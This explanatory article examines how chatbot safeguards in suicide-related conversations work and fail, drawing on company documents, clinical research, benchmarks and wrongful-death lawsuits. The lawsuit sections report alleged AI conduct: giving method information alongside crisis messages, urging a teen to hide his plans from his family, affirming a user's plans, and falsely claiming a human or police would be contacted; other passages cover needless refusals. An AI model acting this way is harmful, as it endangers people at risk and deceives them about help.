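# Chatbot safeguards in conversations about suicide: how they fail and the lawsuits over them

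## What a chatbot is supposed to do when a user mentions suicide

Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide, or worried about someone who is, can call or text 988 at any hour. The Find a Helpline directory lists services in other countries.

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer typed messages with text from a large language model, a system that has learned from vast amounts of writing how to continue a conversation. They are general-purpose products that weren't designed as crisis services, but people use them that way. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The companies have therefore built safeguards, which are any parts of the service, inside or outside the model,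 meant to prevent harmful answers.

A plain statement of suicidal intent should be the easiest case for these safeguards, since the chatbot doesn't have to infer what the user means. Chatbots often respond as expected at first, expressing concern and giving a hotline number. But some have then given harmful information or encouragement, either in the same reply or many messages later. The parents of Adam Raine allege this of ChatGPT in a lawsuit over their son's death. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions intent, but give an answer that goes against its safeguards after a long exchange.

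### One message, step by step

This section describes the steps a chatbot is supposed to take when an adult in the United States explicitly says they intend to end their life. The steps are mostly ChatGPT's, because OpenAI has published the most about them, but Claude's are included where Anthropic has described something OpenAI has not.

The content of the model's reply depends mainly on safety training, in which a company teaches the model which requests to decline and how to respond to people at risk. OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and shift into supportive language. Anthropic says it uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model during training for appropriate answers, as judged partly by people's feedback and partly by data the company generates to match its idea of Claude's character. Claude also receives a system prompt,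 a set of instructions placed before every conversation. These measures give the model a strong tendency to respond appropriately but don't guarantee it, since the model composes a new reply to each message and the training has to work every time.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the rulebook behind the training, forbids the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm. The model should convey that the user is not alone, and should always advise seeking immediate help if the danger is imminent. The same approach applies when the user has not stated any intent but the context strongly suggests a risk to life. The model also must not change the subject or quit the conversation.

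OpenAI's rulebook includes sample replies to a user who admits to suicidal thoughts. The approved reply acknowledges the feeling, suggests talking to someone the user trusts, and gives crisis numbers. Three other replies are marked as violations. One only recommends a therapist and a hotline, one insists that life has much to offer, and one proposes another topic. A crisis referral alone therefore falls short of OpenAI's own standard. OpenAI added stricter principles for users aged 13 to 17 in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). The rulebook describes how models should be trained to respond, but it does not block replies that break its rules.

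Separate programs called classifiers handle interception by scoring messages for signs of risk. Some of OpenAI's classifiers score the model's replies and block those that break its safety training, with stronger protection for minors and people who are not logged in. OpenAI conceded in August 2025 that these classifiers had failed to block some replies, usually because they underestimated how serious the content was. Other classifiers look for people who may need help and trigger an offer of resources.

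Messages that need attention are rare, which makes both jobs hard. Suppose they make up one message in 10,000, and a classifier correctly labels 99% of them and 99% of all other messages. In a million messages, it catches 99 of the 100 that need attention but also flags about 10,000 that don't. OpenAI compares this to screening for a rare disease, and accepts some false alarms to catch enough real cases. This probably explains much of how the companies arrange their safeguards, since a false alarm that only adds a hotline number does little harm, while one that cuts people off does much more.

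The crisis banner is the simpler kind of intervention. On Claude's consumer service, a small model scans the conversation and shows a panel of helplines when it detects possible suicidal thoughts or fiction centred on suicide. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, a detection system separate from Claude produces the banner, so a correct banner can appear beside a bad reply. The user can dismiss the banner, and once shown, it doesn't appear again for about two hours. Under Anthropic's published protocol, Claude should remain supportive after the banner appears and keep encouraging the user to contact other people.

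ChatGPT may also switch models partway through a conversation. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI said it would send messages in which its system detected acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through the context before answering. In the company's tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently. By October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), users who had picked a non-reasoning model would instead go to GPT-5 Instant for a quicker reply. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reposted by the blogger Simon Willison that the switch is temporary and works message by message. A later message that does not look sensitive can go back to the original model.

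In May 2026 OpenAI introduced safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier signs of risk that ChatGPT can use later, including in a new chat. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that the notes are kept for a limited time and used only when a serious safety concern makes them relevant.

Bringing in another person is the last step, if it happens at all. In August 2025 OpenAI sent conversations to human reviewers when users seemed to be planning to harm others, but it said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy. Parental controls followed that autumn. If the system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress in a linked teenager's account, OpenAI may notify the parents, and its October 2025 document also mentions emergency responders. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*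 (2026) describes a similar feature for adults. A user names one adult, who must accept the role. If automated monitoring later flags a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person, and a small team aims to review the case in under an hour. The notice gives the general reason for concern but includes no part of the chat. The police referrals in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) still concern harm to others. For adults who have not named a contact, OpenAI describes providing hotline numbers and encouraging users to call them, but no step in which the company brings in another person.

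| Part of the service | What it does | Can it stop a harmful reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Shapes the reply | Yes, but it has to work again at each turn |
| Written rules | Set the target for training | No |
| Blocking classifier | Scores the reply and withholds it | Yes, if it judges the severity correctly |
| Crisis banner | Adds helplines to the screen | No |
| Model switch | Gives the message to another model | Only if the second model answers better |
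| Safety summary | Carries earlier warning signs forward | Only by informing the next reply |
| Human review and notices | Alert a parent or chosen contact | No, they come after the reply |

Two of the measures in that table can block a reply, but none ends the conversation. Google's approach comes closest. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, summarises it as redirecting the user to crisis resources, without continuing the conversation, when a prompt scores high for self-harm risk. The other companies' chatbots continue the conversation for reasons that come from clinical practice.

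### What clinicians count as a good response

Clinicians distinguish levels of suicidal thinking and behavior rather than sorting people into suicidal and not suicidal. Passive thoughts are a wish to be dead without any intent to act on it. Active thoughts are about killing oneself, and they become more dangerous as the person develops intent and a plan. The next levels are preparation and an attempt. Clinicians can describe these levels in the same terms by using the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard set of questions. As Saltz and Leibowicz point out, people move up and down these levels, sometimes within a single conversation, so a chatbot that judged the level correctly at the tenth message may have it wrong by the fortieth.

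Knowing the level of risk also does not make it possible to predict who will die by suicide. The strongest predictor is past behaviour, and most chatbots have no record of it. Even with a full history, prediction is poor. The primer cites an estimate by Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, that of a hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. It would be unreasonable to expect a chatbot to predict better than that, but its reply should fit what the person has disclosed.

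For the content of such a reply, the primer relies on five behaviours that Santos and colleagues defined in 2025 with four licensed mental health professionals. A good response

- names the risk openly,
- expresses concern,
- encourages the person to seek help,
- gives a specific resource such as a hotline,
- and invites the person to keep talking.

Two clinical practices go further than a single reply can. A safety plan is a short document that a person and a helper write together, listing warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and steps to make the surroundings safer. Saltz and Leibowicz say that telling someone to call 988 is not a safety plan. In a warm handoff, a provider personally connects someone to the next level of care. Participants in the Partnership on AI's March 2026 workshop called this a largely unsolved design problem for chatbots.

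Experts do not always agree on particular replies. When OpenAI had clinicians rate ChatGPT's answers as desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time, which limits how precise any score in this field can be. Still, no standard described here allows a chatbot to supply a method or encourage suicide.

### Why a flat refusal can also do harm

Chatbots most often drop the fifth behaviour on the list, inviting the user to say more. Judd (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, tested an open model, OLMo-2-32b, in conversations of several turns and found that it became less likely to invite further talk as the user gave more signs of risk. In clinical practice, more signs of risk are a reason to invite more talk.

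People who turn to a chatbot in a mental health crisis often have few alternatives. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected written accounts from 53 adults who had done so, many because they could not reach a professional or feared being a burden to someone. Hotlines reduce immediate risk for those who call, but few people use a number given without context, which is roughly what a bare referral offers. Ajmani and colleagues propose judging the conversation by whether it leaves the person more ready to take a positive step and de-escalates any harmful action they were considering.

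Mental health professionals seem to view chatbot refusals slightly more favorably than users do, though both groups rate them close to neutral. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked 32 users and 21 professionals to rate examples of chatbots declining to engage, on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Professionals averaged 4.07 and users 3.64. The samples are small, and the examples came from news stories and Reddit posts, where bad experiences are over-represented.

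*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes declining to help with self-harm from declining to engage with the person. The study tested eight models on social-media posts disclosing suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Another model graded each reply for refusal and for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the disclosure or giving wrong information. Without special instructions, Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini refused most often, declining to engage with 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the dataset. Most of the other models rarely refused, but many of their replies still had faults.

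Two remedies did not work. Labelling the posts with the suicidal themes in them made the models more willing to engage, but on the Reddit posts four of the eight models gave significantly more faulty replies and none gave significantly fewer. The researchers also suppressed refusal directly in two of the models by removing a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals of harmful requests in general. On a set of Reddit posts chosen to include many refusals, this cut the refusal rate of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B from 34% to 0.3% but raised its share of faulty replies from 48% to 72%.

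A protocol written with clinicians did work. It sets out three levels of concern and a response for each, from ordinary empathy at the lowest to immediate safety, crisis resources and trusted people at the highest. With it, faults fell significantly in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, and the models that had refused most refused less. The test used single posts and machine grading, so the result may not carry over to a long conversation. Still, it suggests that a service can engage with a person while keeping the reply safe.

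### Four ways to fail

A service can fail by helping too much or by engaging too little. The tests and lawsuits concern four kinds of failure.

A chatbot misses a risk when it replies without recognising the danger. In one example from OpenAI's rulebook, a user reports a personal disaster and then asks a practical question that is worrying only in that context. The bad reply sympathises and answers the question. This failure ought to be rare when the user states suicidal thoughts, intent or a plan in plain words.

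Harmful compliance is a reply that gives the user information or encouragement that could help them harm themselves, with no crisis message at all.

In a mixed response, the chatbot gives a crisis message but also helps with or encourages suicide, either in the same reply or at another point in the conversation. The harm occurs even though the service can produce an appropriate message for someone at risk.

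Needless refusals include declining to engage with someone who has disclosed distress and declining to answer a harmless question because it mentions suicide. In a RAND study that the Partnership on AI primer quotes, Gemini would not directly answer how many people in the United States die by suicide each year. Declining to describe a suicide method is not a needless refusal, as long as the chatbot keeps engaging with the person who asked.

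Simple scoring misses these failures. Checking only for a hotline number lets a mixed response pass, and counting every refusal as a success does the same for needless refusals.

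## What the conversations quoted in lawsuits show

Most of what outsiders know about mixed responses in real use comes from complaints, the documents that open lawsuits. A complaint gives one side's account, which the other side answers and a court may test much later. Chatbot quotations in a complaint are therefore allegations, even when they appear to be copied directly from a log.

The Raine case is the most informative because both sides have had access to the chat logs and have described them publicly. ChatGPT sent many crisis messages. The two sides agree that it sent them but disagree about what the logs mean.

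### Crisis messages and practical help in the Raine case

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died at 16. In *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), they allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it by late autumn. The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. They allege that by March 2025 he was spending almost four hours a day on ChatGPT, and that he and the chatbot eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day.

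Adam first mentioned suicide in December, as a thought he found calming and did not mean to act on. ChatGPT allegedly replied that he was not alone, that he had nothing to be ashamed of, and that many anxious people take comfort in such thoughts. The part of the reply that his parents quote expresses concern, but it does not encourage him to seek help or give him a hotline, which are two of the five behaviours clinicians look for.

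The harmful answers allegedly began in January 2025. When Adam asked about a method, ChatGPT gave detailed information, sometimes with crisis resources, and then answered his more specific follow-up questions. By March he was stating his intent outright, including that he meant to act that night. His parents say ChatGPT responded to these messages by gently suggesting that he reach out for help, then continued the conversation.

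In one exchange from that month, ChatGPT at first declined to answer a practical question from Adam and gave him crisis resources. After he offered a harmless reason for asking, it allegedly answered. His earlier disclosures were still in the conversation history, and the information was as dangerous as before.

Adam allegedly told ChatGPT about his earlier suicide attempts, so it had a record of his past behaviour, which most chatbots lack. After one disclosure, it warned him that his life could be at risk and suggested medical attention. A few hours later, the Raines allege, it advised him not to confide in his mother.

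That advice is as important to the family's case as the practical information, because OpenAI wants its models to steer people at risk towards other people. After Adam described a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT allegedly replied that it would be wise, for now, not to open up to her about this kind of pain. When he wrote that he wanted someone at home to find a sign of his plans and stop him, it allegedly asked him to keep the sign out of sight and let their conversation be the first place where someone saw him. It then offered to help him work out whom he might safely tell, or to keep the matter between them.

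In the last conversation, ChatGPT allegedly assessed the practical side of what Adam was preparing and, in the same message, offered to talk about whatever lay behind the question. When he made his purpose plain, ChatGPT acknowledged it in its next reply and confirmed the practical point anyway.

### What the family's counts measure

The complaint also has figures for the whole period, which the family's *First Amended Complaint* repeats unchanged.

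| What the Raines counted | Alleged figure |
|---|---|
| Adam's mentions of suicide | 213 |
| ChatGPT's mentions of suicide | 1,275 |
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Flagged messages scoring over 50% confidence | 181 |
| Flagged messages scoring over 90% confidence | 23 |
| Flagged messages per week, December 2024 | 2 to 3 |
| Flagged messages per week, April 2025 | More than 20 |

ChatGPT mentioned suicide about six times as often as Adam did. This ratio is weaker evidence against ChatGPT than it appears, because a count of mentions doesn't distinguish an offer of help from an answer about methods. Each time a chatbot gives the full name of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, the count goes up by one. Chatbots also tend to write longer messages than their users. Even a model that followed OpenAI's rulebook perfectly would probably have had a high count.

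The flags are better evidence, but slightly more than half of the 377 flagged messages scored 50% or lower. The Raines also give no total number of messages alongside the flags, so nobody can calculate what share was flagged. If someone sent 300 harmless messages a day, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce about 21 flags a week, which is close to what the Raines allege for April. The messages they quote were plainly not false alarms, but that is clear only from their content. The 23 messages with scores over 90% are harder to dismiss as false alarms, and a running total of the flags on the account would have given OpenAI good reason to bring in a person well before April.

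It is also unclear when the classifier produced these scores. The Raines present them as recorded by OpenAI's systems in real time. But the scores appear in their original complaint, filed before OpenAI had to hand over internal records, and the Raines attribute them to OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that outside developers can also use. Someone may have run the logs through that tool after Adam's death. If so, the scores would show what OpenAI's technology could detect, but not what the company's own systems flagged at the time.

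The classifier seems to have missed the most important item, the last photograph Adam sent. It allegedly scored the photograph 0% for self-harm risk, although ChatGPT's written reply acknowledged what he was asking. The service apparently had no way to use the model's correct interpretation of the situation to block its reply.

The Raines allege that none of the flags led to any action. They say ChatGPT never ended a conversation with Adam, nobody notified his parents, and nothing forced a handover to human help. They contrast this with ChatGPT's refusal of requests for copyrighted text, and attribute the difference partly to the rules OpenAI wrote for its models.

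These omissions are not equally serious. Ending the conversation is the most debatable remedy because it could leave a person at risk with nobody to talk to, a drawback that withholding the harmful replies does not have. Notifying the parents of a 16-year-old probably has fewer drawbacks than ending the conversation, but the service could not do this in April 2025 because OpenAI introduced parental controls only that autumn. The allegation that no person intervened is therefore consistent with what OpenAI has published about its service at the time.

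### OpenAI's reading of the same logs

OpenAI answered the complaint on 25 November 2025. Its lawyers wrote that ChatGPT had directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals" more than 100 times, according to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication. They argued that the full chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death. They also wrote that Adam had told the chatbot that he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it and that people he reached out to had ignored him.

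The Raines' own evidence supports parts of this. Their complaint quotes Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. In the chats, his father also saw messages "again and again" that urged Adam to contact a helpline, according to a New York Times story in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI.

The Washington Post counted 74 warnings against suicide in account data that the family's lawyers supplied, according to Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. OpenAI's figure of "more than 100" may be higher because it includes directions to trusted people, which could cover a reply suggesting that Adam talk to a friend.

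Both descriptions can be true because they count different replies in the same log. Suppose a chatbot gives a hotline number after each of 100 disclosures and also answers 20 questions about methods. The company's count of 100 referrals and the family's count of 20 dangerous answers would both be accurate, and more referrals wouldn't remove any of those answers. OpenAI's figure does show that the model could detect the risk, so it is hard to explain the harmful replies as a simple failure to detect it.

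The referrals were also infrequent relative to the number of messages. If all of them came after Adam first mentioned suicide in December, they averaged roughly one a day, while he and ChatGPT eventually exchanged hundreds of messages a day. Repeating a hotline number may not help much when the surrounding messages discourage the user from seeking help.

Some replies could support both sides. ChatGPT allegedly offered to help Adam think about whom he could safely tell, or else to keep things between the two of them. OpenAI's lawyers could count that reply as directing him to a trusted person, while the family's lawyers could count it as an attempt to isolate him. It isn't known how OpenAI classified it.

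In August 2025, OpenAI conceded that its safeguards can fail late in a long exchange. It also said, in a passage that Information Age quoted, that it was researching how to keep the model's behaviour robust across multiple conversations. That research is relevant to Adam's case because his disclosures and the replies to them were spread over months of separate chats.

A better measure than either side's total would be whether any reply after each explicit disclosure gave harmful help, and how much later it came. The full transcripts would allow this analysis, but neither side has published one.

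### Six other cases

The other lawsuits only partly fit the Raine pattern. The table compares what each family or its lawyers allege and includes Google's response in the Gavalas case. "Not reported" means the lawyers' public summary leaves the point out, though the full complaint may address it.

| User and service | Had the user spoken explicitly? | When did a crisis message appear? | What allegedly followed? | Was human help promised? |
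|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer, Character.AI | Yes, but only indirectly at the end | Never, according to his mother | The character stayed in its role | No such claim |
| Zane Shamblin, ChatGPT | Yes, repeatedly | After about four and a half hours | Encouragement until the end | Yes, but no one was connected |
| Amaurie Lacey, ChatGPT | Not reported | Not reported | Instructions, after weeks of growing reliance | Not reported |
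| Joshua Enneking, ChatGPT | Yes, in detail | Not reported | The conversation went on for hours | Yes, but no one came |
| Jonathan Gavalas, Gemini | Partly; he spoke of fearing death | Many times, according to Google | Encouragement within a delusion | No such claim |
| Mathias Habib, ChatGPT | Not reported | Not reported | Months of talk that turned him against living | Not reported |

Shamblin, who was 23, wrote repeatedly and openly during his last night about what he was preparing to do. ChatGPT mostly replied with affirmation and sent a hotline number only after about four and a half hours, according to a report carried by the Oregon broadcaster KTVZ. His parents allege that it also repeatedly asked him whether he was ready. *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a summary by Tech Justice Law, one of the organisations representing the family, says the complaint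 includes a transcript of that final exchange. The evidence is therefore fuller than in most of the other cases, though it covers one night.

According to the family, the chatbot responded to explicit statements about suicide for hours without giving a hotline number, and gave one only near the end. This is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation that safeguards work at first and then weaken. However, the user had been talking with the chatbot long before that night, so the safeguard may already have weakened by then.

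Shamblin's parents also allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing him over to a human. According to the law firm McGuireWoods's (2025) summary of the claim, this safety message was false, he was not connected to anyone, and ChatGPT continued the conversation itself.

Joshua Enneking's mother makes a similar and perhaps more serious allegation. According to Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, ChatGPT had told Joshua that if he gave details of an imminent plan, the chat would be escalated for police intervention. On the day he died, in August 2025, he allegedly spent hours giving it those details. His mother's lawyers describe this as a cry for help, but no one came. OpenAI stated that same month that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, so if the allegation is accurate, ChatGPT described a procedure that OpenAI did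 not have.

A language model can easily produce a false promise that human help is coming. It generates plausible text about the service it runs on, whether or not the service works that way, and in a crisis it is plausible to say that help will come. A false promise is arguably worse than a missing hotline number, because someone who believes help is on its way has less reason to call anyone. It would also pass a simple check of the transcript, since a message about human help looks like a correct referral.

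The father of Jonathan Gavalas, an adult, alleges that Gemini drew his son into an elaborate delusion and encouraged his suicide, and that neither self-harm detection nor a human reviewer intervened. Google says Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. As in the Raine case, both accounts could be accurate, because a referral does not by itself stop the conversation or change the story the chatbot is telling.

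Setzer's case is different because the chatbot was playing a fictional character. Character.AI lets users talk to such characters, and Setzer, who was 14, had become attached to one. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he told it about suicidal thoughts. At one point it urged him not to hurt himself, but at another it allegedly asked whether he had a plan and dismissed his doubts about it. In their last exchange, he hinted at suicide without mentioning it, and the character answered as if the hint were part of their story. Garcia has said that no hotline message appeared. Character.AI announced a pop-up with a hotline in October 2024, several months after his death.

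The available accounts of the Lacey and Habib cases don't establish whether a crisis message appeared. Lacey was 17, and Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* describes weeks of growing dependence on ChatGPT followed by explicit instructions. ChatGPT's response to Lacey would count as harmful compliance if it included no crisis message, and as a mixed response if it did.

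Habib's family sued in October 2026. Tech Justice Law says he was 15 and had no history of mental health problems. It alleges that over about three months ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that turned him against living. The group's press release mentions no explicit statement of suicidal intent. If he made none, a safeguard triggered only by such a statement would not have activated, and the chatbot would have failed by missing the risk. The chatbot would also have introduced the dangerous theme itself, whereas in the Raine case both sides accept that suicidal thoughts came first.

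If the allegations are true, explicit phrasing was not enough to produce a safe conversation in at least four of the seven cases: Raine, Shamblin, Enneking and, earlier in his conversations, Setzer.

### The limits of complaints as evidence

Lawyers write complaints to persuade, and they choose excerpts that help their case. For example, in the exchange where ChatGPT first resisted a practical question, the lawyers who wrote the Raine complaint replaced its crisis message with a short note in brackets and then quoted the harmful reply that followed. By OpenAI's count, the logs contain more than 100 crisis messages, so this kind of editing could easily distort a reader's sense of the conversations as a whole.

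OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint used selective portions of the chats that needed more context. OpenAI's own figure is just as selective, since it counts the referrals but not the replies around them. J. Eli Wade-Scott, a lawyer for the Raines, told PolitiFact that it was disingenuous for the company to shift liability.

The full logs could settle much of this, but OpenAI submitted them to the court under seal, so the public cannot read them. The company said it did this because they contain sensitive material. In a December 2025 update, it wrote that the Raine family wanted to keep only a select portion sealed and that it would follow the court's decision. On an ethics blog, Currier (2025) quoted a Washington Post article from the same month, which reported that none of the wrongful-death cases against OpenAI had reached trial and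 that the full conversations were not public.

The accounts above of Lacey, Enneking and Habib rest on summaries by the families' own lawyers, which are weaker evidence than quoted logs. If a summary doesn't mention a crisis message, readers can't tell whether the conversation lacked one or the lawyers left it out.

Even so, the excerpts can support a limited conclusion. OpenAI has publicly objected that they lack context, but it has not called them fabricated. If the quotations are authentic, ChatGPT gave dangerous replies to a user who had plainly stated his intent, regardless of the surrounding text. The excerpts can't establish how often this happens or whether it still does. The four 2025 lawsuits over ChatGPT described here concern GPT-4o, and OpenAI has since changed its models and their safeguards.

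These cases can't show how often chatbots give harmful replies, because they all came to light through a death. OpenAI estimates that about 1,500 in every million ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. Lawyers never see most of their conversations. Some of those people may have received harmful replies and survived, and some may have called a hotline or told a parent because a chatbot suggested it. Nobody sues over a conversation that helped, so the complaints give no count of helpful conversations to compare with the seven cases.

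The quoted conversations also lack a comparison group. To separate their effect from the risk the person already faced, researchers would need people with similar histories who had used no chatbot, or had used one that replied well. Few people at high risk die by suicide, so most would survive even if a chatbot replied badly, though a few would die even if it replied well.

Even if the court unsealed every page of the logs, they would be limited evidence of causation, because they record only what a person typed and what the chatbot replied. They leave out the rest of the person's life and can't show what the person would have done if the reply had been different. An allegation that someone followed specific instructions describes a more direct link than an allegation of general encouragement, but a jury may find either persuasive.

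## Tests that send one message at a time

Complaints can't show how often chatbots give harmful replies, so researchers measure this by writing messages themselves, sending each one many times and counting the results. In a single-turn test, each message starts a new conversation, so the model has no earlier messages to go on.

Most of the results below come from tests run through an API, the interface developers use to connect their software to a model. These tests leave out the chatbot app's crisis banner and any instructions the app adds, so they mainly measure the model's safety training.

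### Thirty questions graded by clinicians

Ryan McBain of RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, led the best-known of these tests. *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* appeared in the journal Psychiatric Services on 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued OpenAI.

McBain and colleagues wrote 30 questions about suicide. Some asked about statistics or policy, some asked for help with suicidal thoughts, and the rest asked about methods or access to them. Thirteen psychiatrists and clinical psychologists rated the risk that someone could use a direct answer to harm themselves. Their average rating put each question at one of five levels, from very low to very high.

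In October 2024 the team sent every question 100 times to each of three models, which produced 9,000 replies. The models were GPT-4o mini (a smaller relative of the model in the Raine case), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. Two researchers coded a reply as direct if it gave specific information that answered the question, and as indirect if it deflected, generalised or refused. Someone who asks for national suicide statistics should get a direct answer, so directness is a warning sign only for questions the clinicians rated as high risk.

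ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini never gave a direct answer to a very-high-risk question in any run. ChatGPT and Claude answered every very-low-risk question, while Gemini answered only 25% of the time. At the high-risk level, just below the top, ChatGPT answered directly 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%, according to Petrova (2025), in *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*.

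ChatGPT answered low-risk questions 73% of the time, slightly less often than high-risk ones. A member of the team says in the Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling?* (2025) that ChatGPT answered one high-risk question, which compared how lethal certain means are, in all 100 runs. Yet it frequently gave no direct answer when asked for online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. When it referred users to a hotline, it consistently gave an older number instead of 988.

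*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026), a review of eleven studies, reports that the odds of a direct answer at the low, medium and high levels of the clinicians' rating did not differ significantly from the odds at the very low level. Below the top level, then, the rating did little to predict whether a chatbot would answer directly. The choice of chatbot was a much better predictor. Claude's odds of answering directly were about twice ChatGPT's, and Gemini's were about a tenth of ChatGPT's.

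Chatbots have had similar trouble rating patients. The review describes a study of veterans in which ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini rated the most acute cases lower than clinicians did and the least acute cases higher. GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran. Some chatbots can recognize good replies, though. RAND's *AI Models Are Skilled at Identifying Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025) describes an earlier test in which two of three chatbots came close to mental health professionals, or beat them, at judging replies to people with suicidal thoughts. Judging someone else's reply is evidently easier for a model than deciding how much of a borderline question to answer.

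Some of the inconsistency at the medium level comes from the mix of questions. Two of the ten are requests for advice about suicidal thoughts, and the other eight are about methods or access to them. A chatbot that helped with the first two and declined the other eight would score 20%, which is arguably close to the best possible result. The clinicians were also a small convenience sample, and a different panel might have placed some questions a level higher or lower.

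### The same questions on later models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced all three models. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) sent the same 30 questions to newer models, again 100 times each. The first version, from January 2026, covered three GPT models and Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, and collected 12,000 replies. A revised version added DeepSeek V3, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K2. Four of the six authors work for the company that makes Ash.

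| Model | Very low risk | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 89% | 62% | 34% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 93% | 69% | 79% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% | 66% | 56% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 36% | 55% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53% | 65% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 63% | 69% | 19% | 2% | 0% |
| Ash | 5% | 27% | 18% | 0% | 0.2% |

Unlike GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 directly answered a steadily smaller share of questions as the risk rose, in line with the clinicians' ratings. Its successor, GPT-5.1, went back to answering 79% of the high-risk questions, and GPT-5.2's share was between the two. A newer model therefore isn't always more cautious, and a good result for one version can't be assumed to hold for the next.

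With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a training method it calls safe completions. Earlier models learned either to comply fully or to refuse. OpenAI says the new method teaches the model to give the most helpful answer it can within safety limits. Even if it encourages more direct answers to borderline questions, the method can't fully explain GPT-5.1's score, because GPT-5, the first model trained this way, gave fewer direct answers to high-risk questions than GPT-4o mini did.

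Ash's low directness scores are also hard to interpret, because they could reflect good judgement or indiscriminate avoidance, as Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge. Ash almost never answered the dangerous questions, but it also gave a direct answer in only 25 of 100 runs when asked for online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. The three GPT models answered that question directly in 84 to 100 runs each.

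A few results are odd enough to call for caution. For example, DeepSeek V3 gave no direct answer in 100 runs to an everyday shopping question that doesn't mention suicide. The model may really have avoided answering every time, but the replies may also have been scored wrongly, because a language model coded them, whereas RAND used two people. For the same reason, small differences between the two studies probably mean little.

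### One question, different answers

A language model can give different answers to the same question. At each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next words and picks one partly at random. A reply to a borderline question can therefore begin with sympathy in one run and with a fact in the next, and the rest of the reply builds on that opening.

RAND's averages for each risk level don't show how much of the inconsistency came from chance and how much from stable differences between questions. ChatGPT's 78% on the five high-risk questions could mean that it answered each of them about 78% of the time, or that it nearly always answered four of them and almost never answered the fifth.

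In *Beyond Simulations*, the same model sometimes answered a question directly in some runs but not in others. GPT-5.1 directly answered three of the five high-risk questions in all 100 runs, another in 73 and the last in 21. GPT-5 was less predictable, directly answering the five questions in 79, 41, 41, 7 and 0 runs. Of the full set of 30 questions, GPT-5 gave a mix of direct and indirect replies to 13, GPT-5.1 to 12 and GPT-5.2 to 13. A tester who sent GPT-5 each high-risk question once could have recorded anywhere from zero to four direct answers from the same model.

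Results varied much less at the very high level. Each of the six general-purpose models got six such questions, and in 35 of those 36 combinations the model gave a direct answer at most once in 100 runs. The exception was GPT-5.1, which answered one question directly in 81 of 100 runs. That question accounts for nearly all of its 14% rate in the table.

### Accounts posing as 13-year-olds

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025) describes a less controlled test that drew wide press coverage. The group campaigns against harmful content online. Its researchers opened three ChatGPT accounts, each registered to an invented 13-year-old in the United States. One persona was depressed and had suicidal thoughts, another was fixated on losing weight, and the third was interested in alcohol and drugs.

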